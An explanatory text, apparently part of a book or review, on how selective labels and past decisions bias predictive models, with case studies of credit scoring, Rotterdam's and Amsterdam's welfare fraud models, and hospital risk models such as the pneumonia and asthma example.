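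The model in this example is unusually rigid because it has only one weight, so anything that raises the prediction for one group must lower it for the other. Adding a constant c would make the scores c + θ for people with x = 1 and c − θ for people with x = −1. Repayments by the approved group are evidence only that c + θ should be higher. If the lender updated its old model by gradient descent, which moves each weight in small steps that reduce the loss, c and θ would rise by the same amount. The refused group's score, c − θ, would stay the same, and the lender would keep refusing them. Missing data are enough to preserve the refusal, but the jump to near certainty depends on the model having only one weight.

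A more realistic simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues also produced a lasting loss that did not keep growing. The simulated lender processed 500 rounds of applications, each time retraining its scorecard on everyone it had accepted so far. The scorecard improved as the data grew, but the share of bad loans among the people it would approve remained, on average, about six percentage points higher than with a scorecard trained on every applicant's outcome. The problem did not show up in tests on accepted borrowers, which put the share of bad loans at about 1.4% when the true figure for new applicants was about 21%.

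Keeping old data may not help much either. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, Valdrighi and colleagues found that a method that reused data from earlier models performed almost identically to ordinary retraining on accepted applicants. Their own method assumes that a refused applicant's chance of repaying lies within a range based on how similar accepted applicants repaid. It then trains the model against the worst case in that range. Of the methods they compared, it came closest to the performance of a model trained on every applicant's repayment outcome.

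To calculate the range, the lender needs to know how sharply the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. A lender with a strict cut-off cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone, because it never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated how sharply the chance can change from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

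### Redlining and location

Some decisions that affect today's lending data are much older than the lenders' files. *Redlining* means denying credit to people because of where they live. In the 1930s a US federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by mortgage risk and marked the lowest grade, "hazardous", in red. *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (2025) describes how redlining denied mortgages to areas with larger shares of minority residents, which then suffered decades of disinvestment.

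Several studies find that the old map areas still differ. Park and Quercia report that the two lowest grades, "declining" and "hazardous", are associated with worse economic conditions in those neighbourhoods eight decades later. *Coloring Inside the Lines* (Gupta 2022) compared the original maps of eleven cities with many plausible alternatives drawn at random by a computer, and found that in 2010 the original boundaries still matched the boundaries between racial groups unusually closely. The maps may not have caused these divisions, since the mapmakers may have followed existing lines. Either way, a detailed address can reveal both an old map grade and the residents' probable race.

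How a credit model might pick up this history depends on what it is trained to predict. If loan officers avoided a formerly redlined area, a model trained on their decisions could learn to avoid it too. A model trained on repayment might score the area lower because its residents had less wealth to fall back on and defaulted more often. Its predictions could then be accurate, and replacing prejudiced loan officers would not change them. The model might also have little repayment data from the area. Park and Quercia find that banks covered by the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to encourage local lending, lag behind other lenders in historically redlined neighbourhoods.

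None of this research tests a credit model, and no published study appears to have trained one on lending records and checked whether its refusals follow the 1930s boundaries. Such a study would need precise locations. The LendingClub data in *Hidden Tails* include only the first three digits of each applicant's postcode, which usually cover far too large an area to show which side of a 1930s boundary the applicant lives on.

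Tenev's second experiment comes closest to testing redlining. Tenev took the census tracts (small areas used for population statistics) with the largest shares of Hispanic and Latino residents and changed approvals there to denials, regardless of the applicant's ethnicity, rather than choosing Hispanic and Latino applicants at random. The model knew each applicant's county but not the tract, yet it gave high denial rates to the applicants affected by the simulated rule. It could combine the county with features such as property value to partly reconstruct the tract boundaries missing from its data. The experiment shows that a model can learn a rule based on small districts from coarser information, although the rule was artificial and the districts were not the old redlined ones.

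A correction that had worked fairly well against the random ethnic bias largely failed here. Tenev had a model score each applicant once as Hispanic or Latino and once as not, then kept the more favourable result. About two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic and Latino applicants remained, as did nearly half of the added denials of other applicants. Both groups had been refused in the affected tracts, so changing the ethnicity given to the model barely improved an applicant's score.

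Averaging each applicant's predictions over different counties as well as both ethnicities removed much more of the bias. But it also discarded any useful information about risk that came from knowing the county, and analysts would think to try it only if they suspected that past decisions depended on location.

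## Welfare investigations in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Two Dutch cities trained models on past welfare investigations to help decide whom to investigate next. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021. Amsterdam tested one on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. Both cities had selective labels, because they knew about violations only among people they had investigated. Rotterdam had picked those people in several ways, and pooling the results can make an honest group look dishonest. Amsterdam also measured its staff's mistakes. The groups most affected by them were different from the groups most affected by the mistakes of the model trained on the staff's records.

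### How people got into Rotterdam's records

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, and the city investigates up to 6,000 of them a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the city's risk-scoring model, which gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who obtained the model file and its training data. The group approached dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam would share its code, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

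The training data came from 12,707 past investigations. Each record was labelled by whether investigators had found a violation, either deliberate fraud or an honest mistake such as failing to report a change in living arrangements. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, district, about 20 measures of language and 54 subjective assessments by caseworkers. Comment fields were reduced to whether a caseworker had written anything, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The model combined 500 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before.

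People entered these records in several ways. Rotterdam chose some at random and investigated others after anonymous tips. It also ran themed investigations of chosen groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the themes changed every year. Another Pulitzer Center article describes a man it calls Oran, who was investigated in 2018 as part of a selection of single men, not because of his score. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city built a new model every year using the latest results, so people selected by the model later entered the records too.

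### How pooling the routes distorts the scores

Lighthouse Reports gives the example of a city where tips uncover more violations than other methods and more often concern women. A model trained on the combined records would associate women with violations, even if women and men broke the rules equally often.

In the invented figures below, random checks find violations in 21% of cases, and investigations that follow a tip find them in 60%. Both rates are the same for men and women.

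| | Random checks | Violations found | Checks after a tip | Violations found | Violations in all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 900 | 189 | 100 | 60 | 24.9% |
| Women | 400 | 84 | 600 | 360 | 44.4% |

A model given these 2,000 records without the route would rate women almost 1.8 times as risky as men. If s is the route by which a person with features x came under investigation, the model learns

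$$P(\text{violation} \mid x, \text{investigated}) = \sum_s P(\text{violation} \mid x, s)\,P(s \mid x, \text{investigated})$$

The last factor is the old logging policy. The route, like the district in the loan example, is an unrecorded input that the other features partly reveal. If the data included the route, the difference between men and women in this example would disappear.

By the same arithmetic, a themed investigation can make its target group look more honest than others. If the city checks every young man on welfare in a neighbourhood and 21% have broken a rule, their recorded rate will be 21%, while groups investigated mostly because of tips will have much higher rates. Investigating a group more often adds both violations and clean records to the file. The group's recorded rate rises only if the city selects its members on better evidence, or if staff investigate them more thoroughly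 or judge them more severely. Rotterdam maintains that its staff investigated everyone in the same way, however they were selected.

This also complicates the common claim, which Lighthouse Reports repeats, that such a model creates a feedback loop by directing more investigations at groups it already scores as high risk. In the example, if investigators checked another 1,000 women because of their scores and found violations among 21% of them, the rate in the women's records would fall from 44.4% to 32.7%. The loop would be harder to break if investigators were readier to find fault with people the model had flagged. Errors about low-scoring groups can also last, because few people in those groups are investigated. Partly for this reason, a panel convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit recommended combining risk profiles with random samples (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues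 (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). Rotterdam kept drawing random samples while it used the model.

### Signs of distortion in the data

About half the people in the training data had a violation on record, compared with about 21% in a random sample of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. The city had therefore found many of its cases by methods that picked out likely violators.

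An excess of violators in the records distorts the ranking when the excess differs between groups, as it does in the table. If violators had instead been nearly four times as likely as other people to enter the records, whatever their other features, the violation rate in the records would have risen from 21% to 50%. Every score would have been too high, but the order of the scores, which was all Rotterdam used, would have stayed the same.

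The age distribution suggests that the routes were uneven. People under 27 made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative file of 12,707 would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Even if those 52 had been drawn at random, the violation rate estimated from them would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Yet age was the model's most important input by a wide margin, and being young raised the score. Scores also fell with age among older people, so the higher scores for young people probably came partly from extrapolating a trend among everyone else. The city's register entry lists age among the information the algorithm did not process, which cannot be true of the version that Lighthouse Reports tested.

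### Changing one attribute for everyone

To find out how the model used each attribute, the journalists made copies of the training data in which everyone had the same value for that attribute. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in another, with no other details changed. They ran both copies through the model and compared how many people scored above a high-risk cutoff, set to include the highest-scoring 10% of the original records. This resembles the correspondence test on university applications, except that the journalists edited the model's inputs directly instead of rewriting documents.

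Some inputs depended on others. A person could not be childless and have two children, so the journalists changed such fields together, following more than 130 rules they found in the city's code and data. They also compared real groups without changing anything, and the two methods sometimes gave quite different results:

| Attribute | Comparing real groups | Changing the attribute for everyone |
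|---|---|---|
| Had not met the Dutch language requirement | almost 2 times as likely to be high-risk | more than 1.5 times as likely |
| Woman | average score 0.01 higher than men's | average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parent | 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group | 1.09 times, with one child |

The language requirement was only one of about 20 language inputs. When the journalists changed the measures of Dutch proficiency together, the model was 2.22 times as likely to rate people high-risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The model had no field for ethnicity, but language is a strong proxy for it among Rotterdam's welfare recipients.

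Changing everyone's recorded sex from male to female made them 1.25 times as likely to be rated high-risk. The gap in average scores between real men and women was smaller, because other features of the women in the data, possibly better Dutch, partly offset the penalty for being a woman. By contrast, parenthood itself had a small effect, and most of the difference between parents and other people came from features that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. A city that relied on the rescoring test alone would have greatly underestimated how often its model flagged parents.

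The journalists tested district mainly in combination with other features. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. His rank was 16,815, and people ranked above about 27,000 risked investigation. Changing his language from Dutch to Arabic and making him a migrant raised his rank by 3,396. Moving him to a shared flat in a neighbourhood with a migrant majority added 5,245, and a caseworker's doubt that he would find a job added 3,290, which put him above the investigation threshold. Because the move changed both his neighbourhood and whether he had flatmates, the test does not isolate the district's effect.

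Some of the rescored profiles described people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a small child, and how a model scores them matters little in practice. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones and got mostly similar results.

### What Rotterdam withheld

These tests show how the model scored people, but not how it came to score them that way. Rotterdam refused to release the violation labels or say how each person came to be investigated. The model may have penalized poor Dutch because people who spoke it poorly did break the rules more often, especially since the label counted honest mistakes and some recipients may not have understood the reporting duties. The penalty could also have come from how people were selected for investigation, from investigators who judged migrants more harshly, or from chance patterns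 in data with hundreds of inputs. Nobody outside the city government can tell which past practice, if any, produced a particular weight.

Rotterdam could narrow this down by training a model only on the people it had chosen at random. If the penalty disappeared, it probably came from how the city selected people to investigate. If it remained, it could still reflect harsh judgements, because investigators also decided what counted as a violation in the random sample. Oran's case shows how those judgements can be wrong. The city pursued him for fraud over a documented family loan and withheld €6,000, and he cleared his name only in June 2021, after two court appeals. If his record was in the training data, it may well have been marked as a violation.

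Historical evidence cannot settle the question either. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that model inputs such as language courses and past partners continued a long Dutch practice of policing migrant mothers on welfare. This history makes it plausible that old suspicions influenced what the city recorded, but it does not link any particular suspicion to a weight in the model.

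After criticism from the city's Court of Audit, Rotterdam stopped using the model and tried to develop a better one. The city gave up because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills were proxies for origin. El Aazani and colleagues' panel also judged district, gender and low literacy unsuitable for selecting people, though it accepted age.

### Amsterdam's model of the first screening

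In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each new application for welfare and sends doubtful ones to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to replicate this first screening by the caseworker.

More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more incorrect applications, and projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city argued that the model judged applications better than an employee could and treated most groups more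 equally. It added that, as a safeguard, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and postcode, and dropped age after a council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff could see which facts had raised an applicant's score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

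Amsterdam trained its model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half the records were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city conceded that its staff had applied the label subjectively. The label was therefore partly an outcome and partly a decision, because employees assigned it after an investigation, based on whether they thought the investigation had been worthwhile.

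### Four measures of unequal treatment

The city wanted to know whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others. There are several ways to measure this, and they can give opposite answers. Write TP for the number of people flagged correctly, FP for those flagged wrongly, TN for those rightly left alone and FN for those the model should have flagged but missed. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

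| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

*Statistical parity* requires the model to flag the same proportion of each group. The *false positive share* is the proportion of a whole group that the model flags by mistake. The *false positive rate* is the proportion flagged among people who did not warrant investigation. The *false discovery rate* is the proportion of flagged people who did not warrant investigation. By this last measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, since its flags against them were more often wrong.

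Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its choice still allows innocent people in different groups to face different risks. If p is the proportion of a group that warrants investigation, then

$$\text{false positive share} = \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - p)$$

The figures in the table imply that p was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, a Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, compared with 37% for a non-Dutch one. Both values of p are far above the 7% of people whom caseworkers flagged, so the table does not describe a typical sample of welfare recipients.

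### The staff's errors went the other way

The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The share of people wrongly flagged was 30% higher among applicants without Dutch citizenship than among Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high among people with a non-Western nationality as among those with a Western one. It was 14% higher among men than women.

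The city then made the same comparison for its caseworkers, a check that few agencies run before introducing a model. The caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, and women more often than men. The model was trained on records from this process, but its errors were skewed in the opposite direction.

The most important result from either city is that Amsterdam's model was biased against migrants and men, while its staff were biased against women and Dutch nationals. An auditor who examined only the model or only the staff would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

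A model that copied the caseworkers' decisions would be expected to share their tendencies. But Amsterdam trained its model only on people already under investigation, which can reverse those tendencies. For example, if caseworkers refer 80 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 60 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants to investigators, who correctly find that 36 in each group warranted investigation, the caseworkers have wrongly flagged 44 Dutch and 24 non-Dutch applicants. But in the investigation records, only 45% of the Dutch cases warranted investigation, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch cases. A model trained on these records will treat applicants who resemble the non-Dutch group as riskier, because the caseworkers were more careful about whom they flagged in that group.

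This is the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described in hiring, with suspicion in place of a job offer. It fits the direction of Amsterdam's results, and the 45% and 60% are close to the values of p in the real figures. But other causes could have produced the same pattern. Employees may have been quicker to label non-Dutch people investigation-worthy once a case was open, or incorrect applications may really have been more common in that group. All three explanations would raise the recorded rate among non-Dutch applicants, and the published totals are not enough to tell them apart. If the experts who re-examined the flagged applications also tended to confirm suspicions about migrants, they would have missed some false positives in that group, and the model's real disparity would have been larger than the measured one.

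To separate these causes, the city would need to investigate a random sample of applications, including many that raised no suspicion, to remove the effect of past selection. It would also need to hide applicants' nationality from the employees judging the applications, to limit the effect of prejudice on the labels.

### Reweighting the records

Amsterdam tried to correct the disparity by reweighting its training data, which changes how much each record counts when the model is fitted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the other cases.

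A standard formula with this effect sets the weight of a record from group g with label y at

$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$$

which is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Applied to the 140 investigations in the example above, it gives these weights:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
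| Dutch | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| Non-Dutch | 0.86 | 1.21 |

After weighting, 51% of the cases in each group count as investigation-worthy, so the model can no longer gain accuracy by using its inputs to guess nationality. However, the weights do not depend on why the groups differed. They would remove a distortion if the caseworkers' selection had created the gap, but introduce one if the gap reflected a real difference in incorrect applications.

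The method worked as intended on the 2021–22 applications. People with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The difference between men and women remained, and the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and this gap also widened. The city had not checked whether its model treated parents differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

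### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Both disparities had reversed since the first tests and now matched the caseworkers' in direction. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was hardly any better at identifying applications that warranted investigation.

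The extra investigations were probably due to a cut-off that was too low. The cut-off of 0.56 came from a model trained on data in which over half the cases were worth investigating. If the true share among applicants was 7%, and the training data differed only in containing more such cases, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports also found many more false positives relative to missed cases in the pilot, which is consistent with a low cut-off. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

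A low cut-off does not readily explain why the disparities changed direction. The applicants may have changed. The reweighting compensated for a link between nationality and the label in old investigations. If that link was weaker among applicants in 2023, the same weights would have overcorrected and made the model flag Dutch applicants too often. But the disparity by sex also reversed, and the city had not reweighted for sex. Overcorrection for nationality could explain that reversal only as a side effect, like the one on parents.

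Chance could also explain at least the difference between women and men. Suppose the pilot included 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in about one pilot in six. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the causes of the model's decline are hard to determine.

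The city's published account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, where the city publishes research, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and accuracy barely improved. Its account is better supported because it uses error counts that the city supplied and the journalists published, whereas the platform's summary gives no figures. It is also unclear what the city could have compared the model with. Lighthouse Reports writes that Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, an employee reviewed each application alongside the model.

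Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen every application, although its own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

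## Hospital models that learn what doctors do

Hospitals usually train models on what happened to patients, such as whether they died, rather than on what doctors decided, but doctors' practices still get into these models. A group's low death rate may come from good treatment instead of mild illness, and a blood test at three in the morning suggests that somebody was worried. In a project from the 1990s, models learned to predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, apparently because hospitals had given those patients such intensive care.

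### The pneumonia project

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to help doctors identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which would save money and be more comfortable for mildly ill patients. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of building a model to do this. They used records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record contained 46 facts about the patient, including age, asthma and blood test results, and whether the patient died in hospital. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about 11% had died.

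The models performed similarly. Among the roughly 30% of test patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

But the records covered only people in hospital. To use the models to decide which patients to send home, the team had to assume that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption and wrote that any model would need further evaluation as a decision aid. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the project's rule-learning program, lists the same assumption as a limitation.

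Neither paper mentions the problem with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described it two decades later. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule-learning program had produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

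This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no figures on intensive care to support it. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia than they required of others, in which case the admitted asthma patients would have survived more often even with the same treatment. The records could not show whether this happened, because they left out everyone doctors had sent home.

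### How the rule came to light

The program wrote rules that a doctor could read. One published rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. The asthma rule was just as easy to read, and a doctor would recognize it as bad advice. But finding it took some patience, because the rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules.

The neural network in that comparison had about 600 numerical weights. Each of its eight intermediate units combined all the facts about a patient, so no single weight showed what the network had learned about asthma. Caruana and colleagues were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern as the rules, but they report no test of this. The team could have checked by scoring the same patients with and without asthma, much as journalists later did with language and sex in Rotterdam's welfare model. But it would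 first have needed a reason to ask about asthma, and it got that reason from the rules.

The team also knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without those patients. It rejected the network because there might be other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also survive more often because they receive more aggressive treatment. The team instead used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the patient's features into a probability. This model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it. On the 14,199 patients, the neural networks' AUROC was only about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. On another pneumonia dataset the gap was much larger, with 0.86 for the neural networks and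 0.77 for logistic regression.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible readable model to the same 14,199 records. If p is the probability of death, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. Researchers can plot every term and delete or redraw any that looks wrong. This *additive model* had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

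The model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before anyone uses the model. The curve for age has a small jump at about 86, which could mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or could be noise, because the estimates are less certain at that age. The plots show which patterns to investigate, but the same curve could come from the disease or from the treatment.

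### A correct prediction that would cost lives

Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 pneumonia patients whose records differ only in whether the patient has asthma. Its doctors sent those with asthma to intensive care and the others to an ordinary ward.

| | Deaths under old care | Deaths if treated at home | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | 10 | 80 | 1% |
| 1,000 patients without asthma | 30 | 40 | 3% |

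The predictions are right for the care these patients received. A test on other past patients would confirm them, because doctors treated those patients the same way.

Now the hospital decides to treat half of such patients at home and chooses those with the lowest predicted risk. It sends home everyone with asthma, and deaths rise from 40 to 110. If it had sent home the patients without asthma, 50 would have died. The model ranked patients by how well they did with treatment, but the hospital needed to know how much worse they would do without it.

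Retraining may not fix this. If the hospital keeps data only on inpatients, the deaths at home never enter its records. If it also follows up patients at home, the next model will learn that people with asthma have an 8% risk, and the hospital will start sending them to intensive care again. They will then look safe in the records again, so the model after that may recommend sending them home.

Removing the asthma field would not be enough either. A model refitted without it would give all 2,000 patients a risk of 2%, still far below the 8% that people with asthma face at home. The real pneumonia records also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, from which a model could partly infer asthma. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the asthma term so that it raises the predicted risk. That would be in the right direction, but the expert could not use records of hospital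 patients to work out how large the increase should be.

### Risk under current care

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, use the term risks "under current care" for predictions like these, which estimate what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they did when the hospital collected the data. Such a prediction alone does not justify giving a patient less treatment or more. A patient's risk may be low because of the treatment, and the model does not predict what extra treatment would achieve for a patient at high risk.

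The problem affects models that doctors use today. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and British doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during the study. A person's score might therefore be low partly because similar people went on to take statins, in which case it would understate the person's risk without them.

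Giving the model a field for treatment does not necessarily help. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model from New Zealand that predicts a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11% for a woman taking blood pressure medication. If the user changes only the medication field to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. Doctors had probably prescribed the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include, so the lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

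Training only on patients who received one treatment has the same weakness. In intensive-care data analysed in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), 19% of 6,493 barely conscious patients on breathing tubes died, compared with 28% of 1,236 similar patients without tubes. A model that ignored the tubes would learn a risk of about 20%, which mostly reflects the death rate of patients who had one. The 28% doesn't measure the risk of withholding a tube either, because doctors chose who received one and may have decided against it for some patients who were already dying.

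Doctors deciding between home and hospital need an estimate of what would happen to the same patient under each option. Van Geloven and colleagues call this *prediction under interventions*. Making this estimate from ordinary records requires data on everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Randomised trials avoid that requirement, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to assign pneumonia patients to home or hospital at random, because some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested instead randomising which doctors see the model's advice, then comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

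### Predicting outcomes from a hospital bill

An itemised bill shows what staff did for a patient but not what they found. A bill for someone with a heart attack might list an electrocardiogram (ECG), aspirin and two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but not the test results. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used such data to find out how well doctors' actions could predict patients' outcomes.

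The researchers had records of 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, all lasting more than a day. Their fullest model used the patient's demographic details, facts available at admission (such as the admitting doctor's specialty) and every charge from the first calendar day. It had no vital signs, test results or doctors' notes. They compared it with published models that used full electronic records from the first 24 hours.

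| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charges model did this well despite some handicaps. If a patient arrived at 11:30 pm, its data covered only half an hour of care. It also had to work across all 973 hospitals, while the developers of the full-record models had tuned them to two.

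A model can therefore predict quite accurately without direct measurements of the patient's body. A high AUROC is weak evidence that a model will give doctors new information, because it may have learned from their orders that they were already worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should at least beat the figures they reported.

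The study doesn't show that the full-record models actually relied on doctors' actions. Doctors order tests and drugs because of a patient's condition, so one model could learn about the condition from the orders and another from the measurements, and both could do well. Some of the signal also had little to do with doctors' suspicions, since demographic and admission details captured most of the predictive power before the researchers added any charges.

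The difference between the scores is also larger than it looks. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the charges model (AUROC 0.89) gave the survivor the higher risk of death 11% of the time, while the full-record model did so 5% of the time. The two sets of patients came from different hospitals, which makes the comparison even rougher. A better test would train three models on the same patients, one using only orders, one using only results, and one using both.

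Another experiment suggests that the meaning of an order depends on the diagnosis. A model trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the general model did. An order for a troponin test reveals little when doctors already know the patient is having a heart attack, but a lot when the patient came in with a cough. However, a hospital would have to know the diagnosis before it could choose the specialised model.

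### When the order matters more than the result

In the pneumonia records, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, meant either a normal result or no recorded result. The additive model treated zero as a sign of low risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically didn't order the test for patients who looked healthy. If so, the model learned partly from doctors' judgements about who needed the test.

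Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied this effect in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. They examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival. The time of day when a doctor ordered a test predicted death, and for some tests it was a better predictor than the result. On average, patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survived more often than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual times.

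*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms in hospital data, explains why the timing of a sample is informative. Staff collect routine samples early in the morning so the results are ready when doctors visit. A sample taken at another time is more likely to come from someone whose symptoms have alarmed the staff. More intensive sampling of sicker patients caused at least part of a daily blood sugar cycle in critically ill patients, which researchers had once taken for a biological rhythm.

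The amount of data in a patient's record can also indicate how sick the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Anaesthetists grade patients' health before an operation. Patients in the fourth class, who are severely ill, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest class. A researcher who includes only patients with complete records will therefore study an unusually sick group.

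Filling in missing test results does not fully remove the information about which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* estimated results for tests that doctors had not ordered, but acknowledges that some information about the testing pattern still reached the model. It includes separate analyses to measure how much that information contributed.

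### Heart attacks and untested patients

Testing decisions can also determine which patients have a label. Schubert and colleagues' ECG models did well on patients who had invasive heart tests but worse than chance on untested ones. The study used two sets of records, the first from the emergency department of an American hospital. There, 2,437 visits led to cardiac catheterisation within ten days, while 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. A major cardiac event followed about 13% of the untested visits within 30 days. The models also did worse than chance at predicting deaths, with AUROCs of 0.387 to 0.442.

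One reason for doubt is that the training label, whether doctors reopened or bypassed an artery, depended partly on the doctors' decisions. Doctors may be reluctant to operate on very frail people, who are also more likely to die. A model that predicts operations could then give frail patients low scores even if their hearts were in danger. The dataset excludes some patients whose other conditions affected their eligibility for testing, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

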